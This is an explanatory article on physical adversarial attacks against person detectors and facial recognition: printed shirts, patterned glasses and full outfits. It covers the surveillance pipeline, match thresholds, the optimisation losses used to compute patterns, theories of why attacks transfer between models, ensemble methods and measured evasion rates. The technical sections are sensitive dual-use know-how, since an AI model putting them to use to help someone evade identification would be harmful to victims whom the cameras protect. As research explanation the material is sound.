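# Physical adversarial attacks on person detection and facial recognition as a tool of resistance

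## How cameras find and identify people, and what it means to fool them

A physical adversarial attack alters the scene in front of a camera, for example with a printed shirt, glasses or makeup, so that image-recognition software misinterprets it. The software may fail to detect a person, or it may detect the person but fail to identify them correctly. A human looking at the same footage usually makes neither mistake. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists printed eyeglass frames that misled facial recognition in 2016 among the earliest cases.

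Interest in such tricks has grown with the number of cameras. Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026), a digest of surveillance news, links to a report that the city's police want facial recognition on 60,000 cameras by 2028. Computer Weekly reports that London's Metropolitan Police will mount cameras on lampposts across the West End by the end of 2026 and monitor them remotely. A cheap way to stay anonymous under such a network could matter a great deal to a protester or a dissident. It would also help a man wanted for assault. The Metropolitan Police credit the technology with about 2,500 arrests since the start of 2024, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). The force told the BBC that more than a quarter of the people it arrested this way in the year to September 2025 were involved in violence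 against women and girls (*'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*). The people those cameras protect also have a stake in whether the cameras work. Security researchers call the person in the patterned shirt the attacker and whoever runs or supplies the cameras the defender, without implying that either is in the right.

### From the lens to the alert

Suppose a woman crosses a square with cameras on its lampposts. Light from her face and clothes passes through a lens onto a sensor, and the camera then corrects the colours and compresses the video. Any pattern on her clothes has to survive these steps. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, note that early printed patterns lost much of their effect in realistic capture because their designers had not modelled them. Glare, rain and distance can also make capture fail. College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), written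 for British forces, defines a "zone of recognition" as the space where faces are sharp and large enough to compare. This zone is generally smaller than the camera's field of view, so the woman can be in the picture without being recognisable. The next camera may have a better angle.

A person detector then draws a box around each human figure in the image and gives each box a confidence score. When it misses someone, it draws no box, so the system doesn't count her or set off a "person present" alarm. The recording is unchanged, and anyone who plays it back will see her. TechSpot noted in August 2026 that people wearing the patterned fabrics of Bill Swearingen, an American security researcher, still appear in the footage, though the software may not flag them. Avoiding automatic detection has some value where there is far more footage than staff can watch, but very little once somebody has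 a reason to look.

Next, a face detector locates faces before the software tries to identify them. *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) lists poor lighting, partial covering and facial expression as ordinary causes of failure at this step. If the detector finds a face, an alignment step locates the eyes, nose and mouth and turns the cropped image into a standard frontal view. If the alignment is wrong, every later step works from a distorted face. The software cannot start an identity search from a face it never finds, but the video still shows the woman's clothes, build and walk.

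A neural network then turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face (British police documents call it a template). *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021) explains that training moves the embeddings of the same person's photographs closer together and those of different people further apart. Failure at this stage is the hardest to notice, because the system has drawn a box around the face and the picture is clear, even though its embedding is far from those of the woman's other photographs.

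The system compares her embedding with those on a watchlist, a set of faces the operator wants to find. Strictly speaking, facial recognition is this comparison, used either to confirm a claimed identity or to find an unknown one. It can miss a match it should have made, or match a face to somebody else. Operators differ in what they keep when there is no match. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* says that British police systems blur the faces of people not on the list and delete their biometric data immediately. Other products have kept much more. The Markup's *This Manual for a Popular Facial Recognition Tool Shows Just How Much* (2021) described a user guide for AnyVision's software, which logged every face on camera, whether or not it was on a watchlist, and grouped the faces that seemed to belong to one person. With a system like that, a single later match could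 link a name to weeks of earlier sightings.

Someone who passes a live facial recognition check may be identified later, because police can also search with a still from ordinary CCTV. They ran 252,798 such retrospective searches in England and Wales in 2024, according to the UK Parliament's science office, POST.

Tracking software links the woman's appearances from frame to frame and sometimes from camera to camera. It fails when the track breaks or jumps from her to a passer-by. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that much of the research has measured the wrong thing, because a pattern that suppresses the detector in one frame may have little practical effect if the system recovers her identity a moment later. Following someone also doesn't require seeing their face. Police in the United States can search the company Flock's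 camera network for people who match a typed description, sometimes across many hundreds of cameras (404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People Not Cars*). A loud patterned shirt could plausibly hide its wearer from a detector but make her very easy to describe in such a search.

If the comparison yields a match, the system alerts an officer, who looks at the two pictures and decides whether to approach her. An attack that prevents the alert avoids this check, but if an attack gets her matched to a stranger, the officer should in principle notice that the faces differ. In practice, the check may be weak. According to Computer Weekly, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who observed the Metropolitan Police's early trials, reported in 2019 a "presumption to intervene" among officers, who tended to act on the system's suggestions.

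All of this assumes an operator who scans crowds. Wenger and colleagues point out that tools against facial recognition are generally built on the same assumption, and would probably fail against someone determined to identify one particular person, because someone that determined has better means available.

### Scores and thresholds

Detection and recognition systems both produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which it counts as a detection or a match. Suppose the threshold for a face match is 55, and the woman's bare face scores 70 against her watchlist photograph. She puts on patterned glasses and the score drops to 58. The alert still goes off, so the glasses appear to have had no effect. A better pair lowers the score to 52, which prevents the alert. If the operator then lowers the threshold to 50, the better pair stops working, even though neither the glasses nor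 the recognition model has changed.

Operators do not keep the threshold very low because false alerts multiply. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives figures for this tradeoff. The laboratory ran police video from 2022 against a watchlist of about 180,000 images. In the video, 401 volunteers walked past live cameras in London and Cardiff, making almost 4,000 passes in all.

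| Threshold | Passes by listed volunteers that gave a correct match | False alerts in the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 55 to 45 would catch a few more of the people on the list, but it would produce about seven times as many false alerts. At 45, the false alert rate also differed by race, at 3.52% for black volunteers and 0.12% for white ones. Shorter watchlists produce fewer false alerts, and with 1,800 images the laboratory expects only about one in 8,300 passes at 45. A defender with a short list therefore has some room to respond to an attack just by lowering the threshold.

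In the same table, at a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, about one pass in nine produced no match even though nobody was trying to hide. A few volunteers wore sunhats or sunglasses, but conditions were otherwise favorable, with watchlist photographs taken the same day. So a person who walks past a camera once in glasses meant to fool it and hears of no alert has little evidence that they worked. The same problem applies to clothing, so a careful experiment on an adversarial shirt also tests a plain shirt of the same cut and coverage, to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the body.

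Different products use different scoring scales. POST mentions a threshold of 0.6 in some police systems. The open-source camera program Frigate uses a default threshold of 0.7 for deciding that something is a face and 0.9 for attaching a name to it (Frigate's *Face Recognition*). An attack may defeat either check without affecting the other.

### Why a shirt and a pair of glasses are different attacks

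News coverage often confuses person detection with facial recognition. Swearingen asked in a conference talk whether clothing could fool facial recognition, but the notes to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* describe the two as different problems. They differ because facial recognition software crops the image to the face, removing the shirt, before a model computes an embedding. A pattern meant to change the embedding therefore has to be on the face or right beside it.

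Attacks on the two systems also have different goals. An attack on a person detector is meant to lower its score for the general category "person", so one design might work for any wearer. NIST notes that object detectors are harder to attack than simple image classifiers, because the pattern has to defeat many candidate boxes at different scales. An attack on facial recognition is meant to make the system rate one particular face as less similar to photographs of the same person, and a design that does this for one person may do nothing for another.

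Person detection and facial recognition are sometimes linked. Milestone Systems' *How face recognition works and how to use it responsibly* describes how BriefCam, a commercial video-search product, first finds objects, then picks out the people, and only then extracts faces and looks for matches. In such a system, a shirt that defeats the person detector might also keep the face from being searched. POST's outline of police facial recognition starts with the face, so the shirt should make no difference there.

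### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial pattern is an image computed to make a vision model err when the image appears in the scene. A small pattern is called a patch, and clothing that carries a large one is called an adversarial garment. Evasion means not being detected or matched, while impersonation means being matched to somebody else. Petrelli and colleagues use "impersonation" only when the attacker wants to be matched to a specific person, and "dodging" when a match to anyone else is enough.

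Attack success rate is the share of test images, or of passes before a camera, in which the attack works. These two rates can differ widely, so a reported figure means little unless the reader knows which one it is. For example, a shirt might hide its wearer in 90% of frames, and a pass might last 30 frames. If the system reports a person after a single detection, and if frames were independent of one another, she would stay hidden for the whole pass only about 4% of the time. Some products can require several consecutive detections before reporting anyone, and the manual page *Detection Preferences*, for the video software SAFR, describes a setting for that number. With the setting at three, the same shirt would work on more than 97% of passes. Neighbouring frames in real video resemble each other, so the true figures would be closer together.

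Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model and can inspect its inner workings. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and see the results. NIST calls everything between the two grey-box. Someone facing a police camera will rarely have its software and usually cannot query it either. The standard workaround is to compute a pattern against a surrogate, a model the attacker does have, and hope that it also works on the target. Researchers call it transfer when it does. A high white-box score is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on the street, unless it is reported with a transfer result. In an adaptive attack, the attacker recomputes the pattern using knowledge of the defence it has to beat. NIST treats testing against adaptive attacks as the proper standard for any defence.

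### Patterns, coverings and light

People can defeat a camera system in three ways: with obstruction, an attack on the sensor, or a computed pattern. People at protests have mostly used the first two. Obstruction, with a mask or an umbrella, removes information from the image. It requires no knowledge of the model and also works against human viewers, but it is obvious and sometimes illegal. POST notes that in areas of England and Wales under a "section 60AA" order, people may not be free to keep their faces covered. An attack on the sensor, such as a bright light aimed at the lens, spoils the image for as long as the light stays on target, and an operator watching the screen can see that something is wrong. A computed pattern leaves the image clean and causes errors only in the software.

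These categories overlap somewhat. A projector that casts a computed pattern onto a face uses light, but it counts as a pattern attack because the camera's sensor still works normally. Patterned glasses also cover some skin, which is another reason for controls. A pattern designed for ordinary colour cameras may have no effect on a thermal camera, which records heat, while an umbrella may well block the view of both.

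Outside research, simple methods seem to dominate. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. It also cites an analysis of 100 images that had caused problems for a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, which found cropping, masking and blurring but no optimised patterns. Neither case involved street cameras, but both suggest that people with a strong motive tend to try easy methods first.

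### One trick and many machines

Computed patterns offer the prospect of scale, which an umbrella does not. A homogeneous fleet is a set of cameras, drones or robots that all run the same model on the same kind of sensor. Wenger and colleagues observe that many operators, including large companies and government agencies, buy or license a trained recognition model instead of building one. British police forces mostly use software from a few companies, among them NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, and in January 2026 the Home Office announced plans to buy 40 more facial recognition vans. Those vans would be a homogeneous fleet if they all used the same model and type of camera.

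A trick that disables one machine may not disable every machine of the same kind. Identical software makes identical errors on identical images, but two cameras on different streets never receive identical images, because distance, angle and light vary. Even if one trick worked on all of them, it might not work for long. The defender can change a threshold in minutes, may replace the model within weeks or months, and can apply the same repair to the whole fleet.

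## Theory: why one pattern can fool many models

To compute an adversarial pattern, an attacker needs a detector they can run themselves and a program that keeps adjusting the pattern until the detector no longer detects people. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, published the basic method for hiding a person. They pasted a square of random colours onto the people in a set of photographs and ran the detector on the result. The detector is a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic, so the program can use calculus to work out how a small change to each pixel of the square would raise or lower the detector's score. Leaving the network fixed, unlike in ordinary training, the program changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score, pastes the new square onto more photographs, and repeats.

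### What the program minimises

The program tries to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. Published versions differ in detail, but for a person detector the loss looks roughly like this:

$$L(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\,S(x_i \oplus t(p))\,\big] + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(p) + \beta\,\mathrm{NPS}(p)$$

- $p$ is the pattern, and $x_i$ is one of $N$ training photographs of people.
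- $t$ is a random change to the pattern's appearance, such as a tilt or a shadow, and $T$ is the range of changes from which the program draws it.
- $\oplus$ means pasting the changed pattern onto the person in the photograph.
- $S$ is the highest score the detector gives to any "person" box in the resulting image.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many random draws of $t$.
- $\mathrm{TV}$ and $\mathrm{NPS}$ are penalties for rough patterns and unprintable colours, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much they count.

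The averaging matters most for physical attacks. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as expectation over transformation, because earlier adversarial images often stopped working after a slight change of angle or light. Suppose one pattern lowers a woman's detection score to 0.05 when she faces the camera but leaves it at 0.85 when she turns a little, while another lowers it to 0.35 in both positions. The averages are 0.45 and 0.35, so the program keeps the second pattern. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the second pattern hides her in both positions, while the first hides her only when she faces the camera. However, a low average doesn't guarantee that she is hidden in every position. Scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 average 0.3, but she would still be detected in the third position.

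Athalye and colleagues tested the idea with a 3D-printed turtle whose painted shell caused an image classifier to label it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints. They also found that an object generally has to be changed more to fool a classifier under a wider range of conditions. To keep the turtle looking like a turtle, they included a penalty for visible change in their loss. Thys and colleagues used no such penalty, which helps explain why their patches are so conspicuous.

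The smoothness penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p) = \sum_{q \in p}\sqrt{(q - q_{\text{below}})^2 + (q - q_{\text{right}})^2}$$

where $q$ is a pixel of the pattern, and $q_{\text{below}}$ and $q_{\text{right}}$ are the pixels just below it and to its right. Fine speckle scores badly, as it should, since a camera across a street would blur it away. Some researchers also expect smooth patterns to transfer better, but the evidence is mixed. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, computed a patch on two detectors and then removed the smoothness penalty. The patch became much weaker against one of those two, but it worked about as well as before on a third detector that had played no part in the computation.

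The printability penalty, or non-printability score, measures how far each pixel lies from the nearest colour that a printer can produce:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(p) = \sum_{q \in p}\,\min_{c \in C}\,|q - c|$$

where $q$ is again a pixel of the pattern and $C$ is the set of printable colours. Thys and colleagues took the idea from the printed eyeglass frames of 2016. Xu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, replaced the penalty with a formula, fitted to test prints, that predicts how each screen colour will look on cloth.

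How well a patch transfers also depends on which score it is designed to lower. Thys and colleagues attacked YOLOv2, a detector that gives each box one score for containing any object and another for each category. When they lowered the "person" score, the resulting patches tended to make the detector classify people as something else, and one patch came to look like a teddy bear to both the detector and people. They point out that such a patch should transfer poorly to a detector that wasn't trained on teddy bears. Lowering the general object score avoided this problem and also worked better.

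### What cloth adds

Thys and colleagues held their patch up on a flat board. A shirt folds, stretches and swings as its wearer walks, and no combination of tilting and resizing reproduces that. Xu and colleagues filmed people walking in a shirt printed with a checkerboard, located the corners of the squares in each frame, and measured how far each corner had moved. They then fitted a thin-plate spline, a formula for bending a flat sheet smoothly so that chosen points land in chosen places:

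$$\Delta(u,v) = a_0 + a_1u + a_2v + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,U(r_i), \qquad U(r) = r^2\log r$$

Here $\Delta$ is how far the point $(u,v)$ on the cloth moves in one direction, and $r_i$ is its distance from the $i$-th of $n$ checkerboard corners. The numbers $a$ and $c$ come from the fit. The first three terms shift and stretch the whole sheet evenly, and the sum adds local bends around the corners. When such warps were left out of the random changes in $T$, the share of simulated frames in which the shirt worked fell from 74% to 48%.

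A spline still treats the shirt as a flat picture. 3D methods start with a digital body wearing a garment made of thousands of small connected faces, wrap the pattern around the garment, and render the result from a chosen viewpoint. The program must then trace changes in the detector's score back through the renderer to the pattern. Athalye and colleagues showed that this can be simple, because once the pose and lighting are fixed, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of the pattern's pixels plus a constant. The whole rendering is therefore $Mp + b$, where $p$ is the pattern, $M$ is a table of weights, and $b$ is the background. The program recomputes $M$ and $b$ for each new pose.

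Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025) object in *AdvReal* that splines stretch the printed texture in ways real fabric doesn't. Their method estimates where the moving body strains the garment, places folds there with some random variation, and limits how far each point can move. It then adjusts the brightness and contrast of the rendered figure to match a street photograph, and combines the loss from these scenes with the loss from ordinary flat pasting. In their simulated tests, adding the fold model alone raised success from 87% to 92% of images. This was a much smaller gain than Xu and colleagues got from their spline, perhaps because the *AdvReal* starting point already included a 3D body.

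As a person moves, a pattern that works in most frames may still fail often enough to set off an alert. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) renders sequences of a walking figure and adds a loss term that rewards long unbroken runs of missed detections.

### The same method for faces

An attack on facial recognition has no "person" score to push down. It works on the distance between two embeddings:

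$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\,d\big(F(x \oplus t(p)),\,F(r)\big)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a picture of the wearer, $r$ is the watchlist photograph, $F$ is the model that turns a face into an embedding, and $d$ is the distance between two embeddings. The system declares a match when $d$ falls below a threshold. To impersonate someone, the attacker replaces $r$ with that person's photograph and minimizes $d$. The smoothness and printability penalties stay the same.

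Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the watchlist photograph has the embedding (3, 4), the woman's bare face today has (3, 5), and the system declares a match at any distance below 2. The distance is 1, so she matches. Colouring the left rim of her glasses in a certain way adds 1.2 to the second number, which moves her to (3, 6.2), a distance of 2.2 and just enough to avoid a match. Colouring only the right rim adds 1.5 to the first number, for a distance of about 1.8, so she still matches. With both rims coloured, she is at (4.5, 6.2), about 2.7 from the photograph.

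When she turns her head, the camera captures the rims at an angle that halves their effect. Her embedding is then (3.75, 5.6), the distance is 1.8, and she matches again. If she faces the camera but the watchlist includes a stranger at (5, 6), her best disguise puts her about 0.5 from him, so the system raises an alert under his name. This can happen because an attack that only pushes an embedding away from one point doesn't control where it ends up.

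### Why a pattern works on a model it was not made for

Suppose a second company's model gives the photograph and the bare face the same embeddings as the first model does, but the coloured rims shift her by (0.3, −1). She moves to (3.3, 4), only 0.3 from the photograph, so the glasses have made her easier to recognise. The loss does not prevent this. Transfer requires the two models to respond to the pattern in similar ways, and researchers disagree about why models often do.

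Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put it down to the training data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. In a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)]$ is positive. It is robust if it still agrees on average after an adversary has made the worst small change to each image:

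$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

where $\delta$ ranges over the permitted small changes. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this test. It might be a faint texture that really does occur more often in pictures of cats. Standard training rewards accuracy alone, so a network will use such features along with ears and tails. Two companies that train on similar pictures will probably pick up many of the same ones, and a pattern that flips those features should fool both models.

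In their main experiment, they took small photographs in ten classes, altered each one slightly so that a standard network put it in a randomly chosen class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the altered collection looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on this collection classified 63% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The alterations must therefore have carried information about the classes.

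To test the link with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a similar mislabelled collection made with one particular network. The designs that learned most from it were also the most easily fooled by attacks computed on that network. The theory predicts this, but the evidence is a correlation across five designs. They accept that some adversarial examples arise in other ways, and cite perturbations built specifically not to transfer, from which a new network could learn nothing useful.

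It is less clear how well the theory applies to a printed shirt. The perturbations in these experiments were nearly invisible, but a shirt can carry shapes that anyone can see, like the accidental teddy bear. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features depend on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If that is right, the theory extends more easily to visible patterns, because models trained for the same task should be even more likely to share robust features.

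An attack succeeds by pushing an image across a model's decision boundary, which separates the images the model puts in one class from those it puts in another. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how close these boundaries are in two networks that read handwritten digits. An image had to move 1.64 units on average, in the attack's direction, to cross the boundary of the network under attack, and the second network's boundary was only about 0.32 units from the first. An attack that slightly overshoots the first boundary will therefore usually cross the second too, and Tramèr and colleagues used attacks of size 5, which overshoot by much more.

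They also counted how many independent directions of attack the models shared. On average, about 25 of the 44 directions that worked on one simple network also worked on a second. For a pair of convolutional networks, the type that many detectors use, about 2 of 15 did. The overlap can therefore be narrow even between networks trained on the same digits, which suggests that an attacker's choice of surrogate matters a good deal.

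*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that transfer depends only on where the two models' boundaries lie relative to the adversarial image. This is true but nearly restates what needs explaining, because transfer means that the image crosses both boundaries. Shared features could explain why the boundaries lie close together, so the two accounts are compatible. A rival explanation is that a network packs many features into limited space, so they overlap and interfere, and attacks exploit the interference. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that attacks transferred 98% of the time between models whose features overlapped in closely similar ways, 33% where the similarity was partial and 5% where there was little. The training data again had a strong influence, because correlations in the data made different models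 arrange their features alike.

None of these accounts makes transfer inevitable, because two models can do the same job on the same pictures and still have different weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues altered two central pixels in pictures of the digits 3 and 7 so that the product of the two pixels revealed which digit was shown. A linear model cannot use a product, so it ignored this clue, while a quadratic model relied on it. Both models were easy to attack, but attacks on one did not work on the other.

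### Shared designs and shared starting weights

Most developers do not train a vision model from scratch. They take a published backbone, the main body of a network, that somebody else has already trained on a large general collection of images, and train it further for their own task. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how much an attack can exploit this shared starting point. They trained 60 detectors of AI-manipulated faces, using every combination of six backbones, two kinds of pre-training and five sets of training images, and tested attacks from each detector on all the others. They then compared pairs that differed in only one respect. The table gives the resulting rise in attack success rate across test images, in percentage points, for two kinds of attack.

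| What the two models share | AutoAttack, a standard test suite | Attack averaged over random changes |
|---|---|---|
| The same backbone | 22 | 13 |
| The same pre-training | 9 | 21 |
| The same training pictures | 3 | 19 |
| Only the same broad type of network | 4 | 7 |

Each factor that two models can share increases transfer, but the ranking of the factors depends on the attack. The right-hand column is probably the better guide to physical patterns, because that attack uses expectation over transformation, which averages over small random rotations, shifts, changes of size and noise. It also transferred better overall than AutoAttack, though the averaging may not be the only reason, since the two attacks differ in other ways. Mamede and colleagues conclude that further training does not erase the sensitivities a model inherits from its pre-training. They trained each combination only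 once and altered images digitally by small amounts, so the exact figures will not carry over to shirts.

### Attacking several models at once

Someone who does not know which model a camera runs can compute the pattern against several, an approach known as an ensemble attack. The simplest version adds up the losses:

$$\min_p\; \sum_{m=1}^{K} w_m L_m(p)$$

where $L_m$ is the loss on the $m$-th of $K$ models and $w_m$ is its weight. A pattern computed on one detector may exploit a quirk of that detector alone. If it has to lower the scores of several, quirks of that kind earn little, and the program is more likely to settle on weaknesses that all of them have. An unknown detector may well have those weaknesses too.

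However, Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *DOEPatch* that simple combinations, such as weighting every model equally, tend to drift in a single direction and so fail to find a pattern that works on every model. Their remedy, which Xu and colleagues also used, is to shift weight during the computation towards whichever model the pattern is currently fooling least. This is called a min-max attack because it minimises the maximum loss across the models.

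A pattern made to fool several models works less well against each one than a pattern made for that model alone. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, a shirt computed against YOLOv2 alone fooled it in 74% of frames, and one computed against Faster R-CNN alone, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, fooled it in 61%. A shirt computed against both with equal weights worked in 60% of frames against YOLOv2 and 32% against Faster R-CNN. With the min-max method, the figures were 53% and 47%. A shirt's surface is limited, and where two models have different weaknesses, the pattern must use part of that surface for each. The doctored digits of Tramèr and colleagues are an extreme example, since fooling both models at once meant combining two separate attacks.

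Adding models does not always help. Zhu and colleagues found that adding Faster R-CNN to a pair of other detectors made their patch much stronger against one of the pair and much weaker against the other. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten image classifiers of identical design that differed only in their random starting point. Attacks transferred well between them, with no apparent difference between attacks computed on one model and on seven. This may be because near-copies have few separate quirks to average out, in which case a varied ensemble should help more than a large one of similar models.

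An easier alternative to using many detectors is to vary a single one. Huang and colleagues (2025) randomly strengthen or weaken parts of one detector at each step, so the pattern has to work against many slightly different versions of it. But all those versions share the original's design and training data, so this probably helps less against a detector built another way.

### What the theory predicts for three kinds of target

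If the target runs the same weights as the attacker's copy, any altered image that fools the copy also fools the target. Gupta and colleagues give a short proof of this for any two networks that compute the same output for every input. But the proof assumes that both networks receive the same altered image, and two cameras never produce identical images. A pattern should therefore work as well on the second camera as on the first only if the random changes used to optimize it covered the second camera's conditions.

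For **the same base model retrained by another vendor**, the theory predicts an intermediate success rate. Under AutoAttack, pairs of Mamede and colleagues' fake-face detectors with the same backbone had average success rates of 21% to 32%, compared with nearly 100% on the model the attack came from and 15% or less for most pairs with different backbones. An attacker who can download the public base model may therefore have a useful surrogate even if the vendor's version is secret. Applying this result to facial recognition is an extrapolation. Half of these detectors began as face-recognition models, but the attacks made them mistake fake faces for real ones, which is different from moving a person's embedding away from that of her photograph.

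Transfer between **unrelated architectures** should be weak on average and hard to predict. Thys and colleagues reported that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, and the shirts that Xu and colleagues designed against one detector worked on the other in only 10% to 13% of simulated frames. Later patches have done better. A 2025 pattern that Huang and colleagues computed on YOLOv2 defeated Faster R-CNN in about half of the simulated images, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer in both directions between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN. But the detectors that Xu, Huang and their colleagues attacked were all trained on the same public photograph collection, so they were unrelated only in design. A detector that a vendor trains on private pictures may be harder to fool.

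A low average success rate can also understate how vulnerable a model is. Across all pairs of different models, Mamede and colleagues' attacks succeeded on only 7% or 20% of images, depending on the method. The figure rose to 64% when they took the best result for each image from a collection of surrogates, none of which had the target's backbone or its full training set. This is an upper bound, because a real attacker would have to find out which attempts had worked, and a person walking past a police camera in one shirt gets no such feedback. Keeping a model secret offers little protection, though, if outsiders can buy the product and test attacks on it.

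### Training models not to share weaknesses

If shared features cause transfer, a defender could try to build models that do not share them. In the simplest case, a thought experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, two models are trained on separate halves of the information in each image, so an attack made specifically for one should not affect the other. In practice, a developer could choose different backbones, pre-training and data, or train two models together and penalise them whenever the same small change misleads both. Matched comparisons by Mamede and colleagues suggest that different pre-training would prevent much of the transfer. Under the averaged attack, success was 27% to 33% between detectors with the same kind of pre-training and 6% to 12% between detectors with different kinds.

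Models often share features because those features are informative, so forcing two models to rely on different ones may make one or both less accurate. The approach also does not stop an attacker who has good surrogates for both models. Tramèr and colleagues expected that attacks on a model trained on all the information would still fool both of the models trained on half of it.

Adversarial training, the standard way to harden a single model, may even weaken the protection that comes from using different models. A developer adds correctly labelled attacked images to the training set so that the model learns to rely on features that small changes cannot flip. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that image classifiers trained this way come to concentrate on the same meaningful regions of a picture, and that an attack that defeats one tends to defeat the others. *Shared Vulnerabilities in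 Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found the same across different architectures. The regions where ordinary classifiers were sensitive to attack had almost no overlap, while those of hardened classifiers consistently overlapped, and even a basic attack transferred between hardened classifiers about as well as one designed for transfer. An operator who hardens every model in a mixed fleet may therefore make each camera harder to fool, but a pattern that fools one would be more likely to fool the rest.

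## Laboratory tests of printed patterns and clothing against person detectors

Since 2019, researchers have moved from printed squares on cardboard to full printed outfits for hiding people from detectors. The best recent outfits keep the wearer undetected in roughly 60% to 95% of filmed frames at a range of a few metres, if the camera runs the detector the outfit was designed to fool and that detector has not been hardened against such attacks. These percentages are hard to compare because research groups measure success differently, and even with a high percentage, the wearer can still be likely to set off an alarm.

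### From a cardboard square to a full outfit

In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé published a patch that hid a person who held it flat on a board in front of their body from YOLOv2. A year later, Xu and colleagues applied the same method to their own training videos and printed the result on a T-shirt, which hid the moving wearer in only 18% of frames.

One shirt, designed to allow for folds, hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of filmed frames, compared with 74% in simulation. A version made for Faster R-CNN worked in 47% of frames, compared with 61% in simulation. The tests used 24 phone videos, each showing two or three people walking, one of them in the shirt. Against YOLOv2, the shirt worked best indoors (64%) and worst outdoors (47%). It worked well up to about 4 m away and 20° from face-on. At 30° the body hid part of the pattern, and beyond 7 m the camera could no longer capture it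 clearly. When the wearer sat down, success fell to 32% even at close range.

In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2020) mainly studied transfer, which is whether a pattern designed to fool one detector also fools others. They computed patterns on a range of detectors, tested them on other detectors, and printed some on posters and clothes.

A patch on the chest disappears from view when its wearer turns round. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdvTexture, a texture that can repeat across a whole garment so that some of it is visible from any angle. Later work suggests that covering the whole garment mattered more than most refinements of the pattern. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested several older patterns by repeating each one over a simulated person's shirt and trousers.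 Against YOLOv5, the success rate of the 2019 patch rose from 13% of images to 62%, and that of AdvTexture from 39% to 97%. The paper's own pattern, a camouflage that a program assembles from small tiles, did only slightly better, at 97.5%. But coverage alone does little, since a random camouflage over the same clothes scored only 13%.

In *UV-Attack* (Li, Liang and Xiao, 2025), a pattern covering only the upper body hid a simulated person from an R-CNN detector in 23% of images. The rate rose to 47% when the pattern also covered the arms, and to 84% when it covered the thighs as well. A printed T-shirt alone is therefore probably a weak version of this attack.

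### Outfits since 2025

Recent designers have mostly worked on movement, because a person's outline changes from frame to frame as they walk, crouch and turn. Li and colleagues optimised their pattern on a digital human that they could put into any pose. The pattern hid the digital human from Fast R-CNN in 93% of images with varied poses. They then used videos of five people to make long-sleeved tops and trousers, and filmed the clothes at 1 to 5 m, indoors and outdoors. The clothes evaded the same detector in 82% of frames, according to the main physical results. But the paper's introduction gives 85%, and a breakdown by scene gives 92% to 98%, so the evasion rate is uncertain by at least several percentage points.

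Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, simulated an entire walk in clothes that swing and fold, and focused the program on the frames where the detector was most confident. They filmed the printed outfit from a height of 2.5 to 3 m, starting about 3 m away, from twelve directions around the wearer. The outfit evaded YOLOv3 in 86% of frames with its patterned hat and 62% without it. Zhou and colleagues think the hat makes this difference because the head is a strong cue that a person is present.

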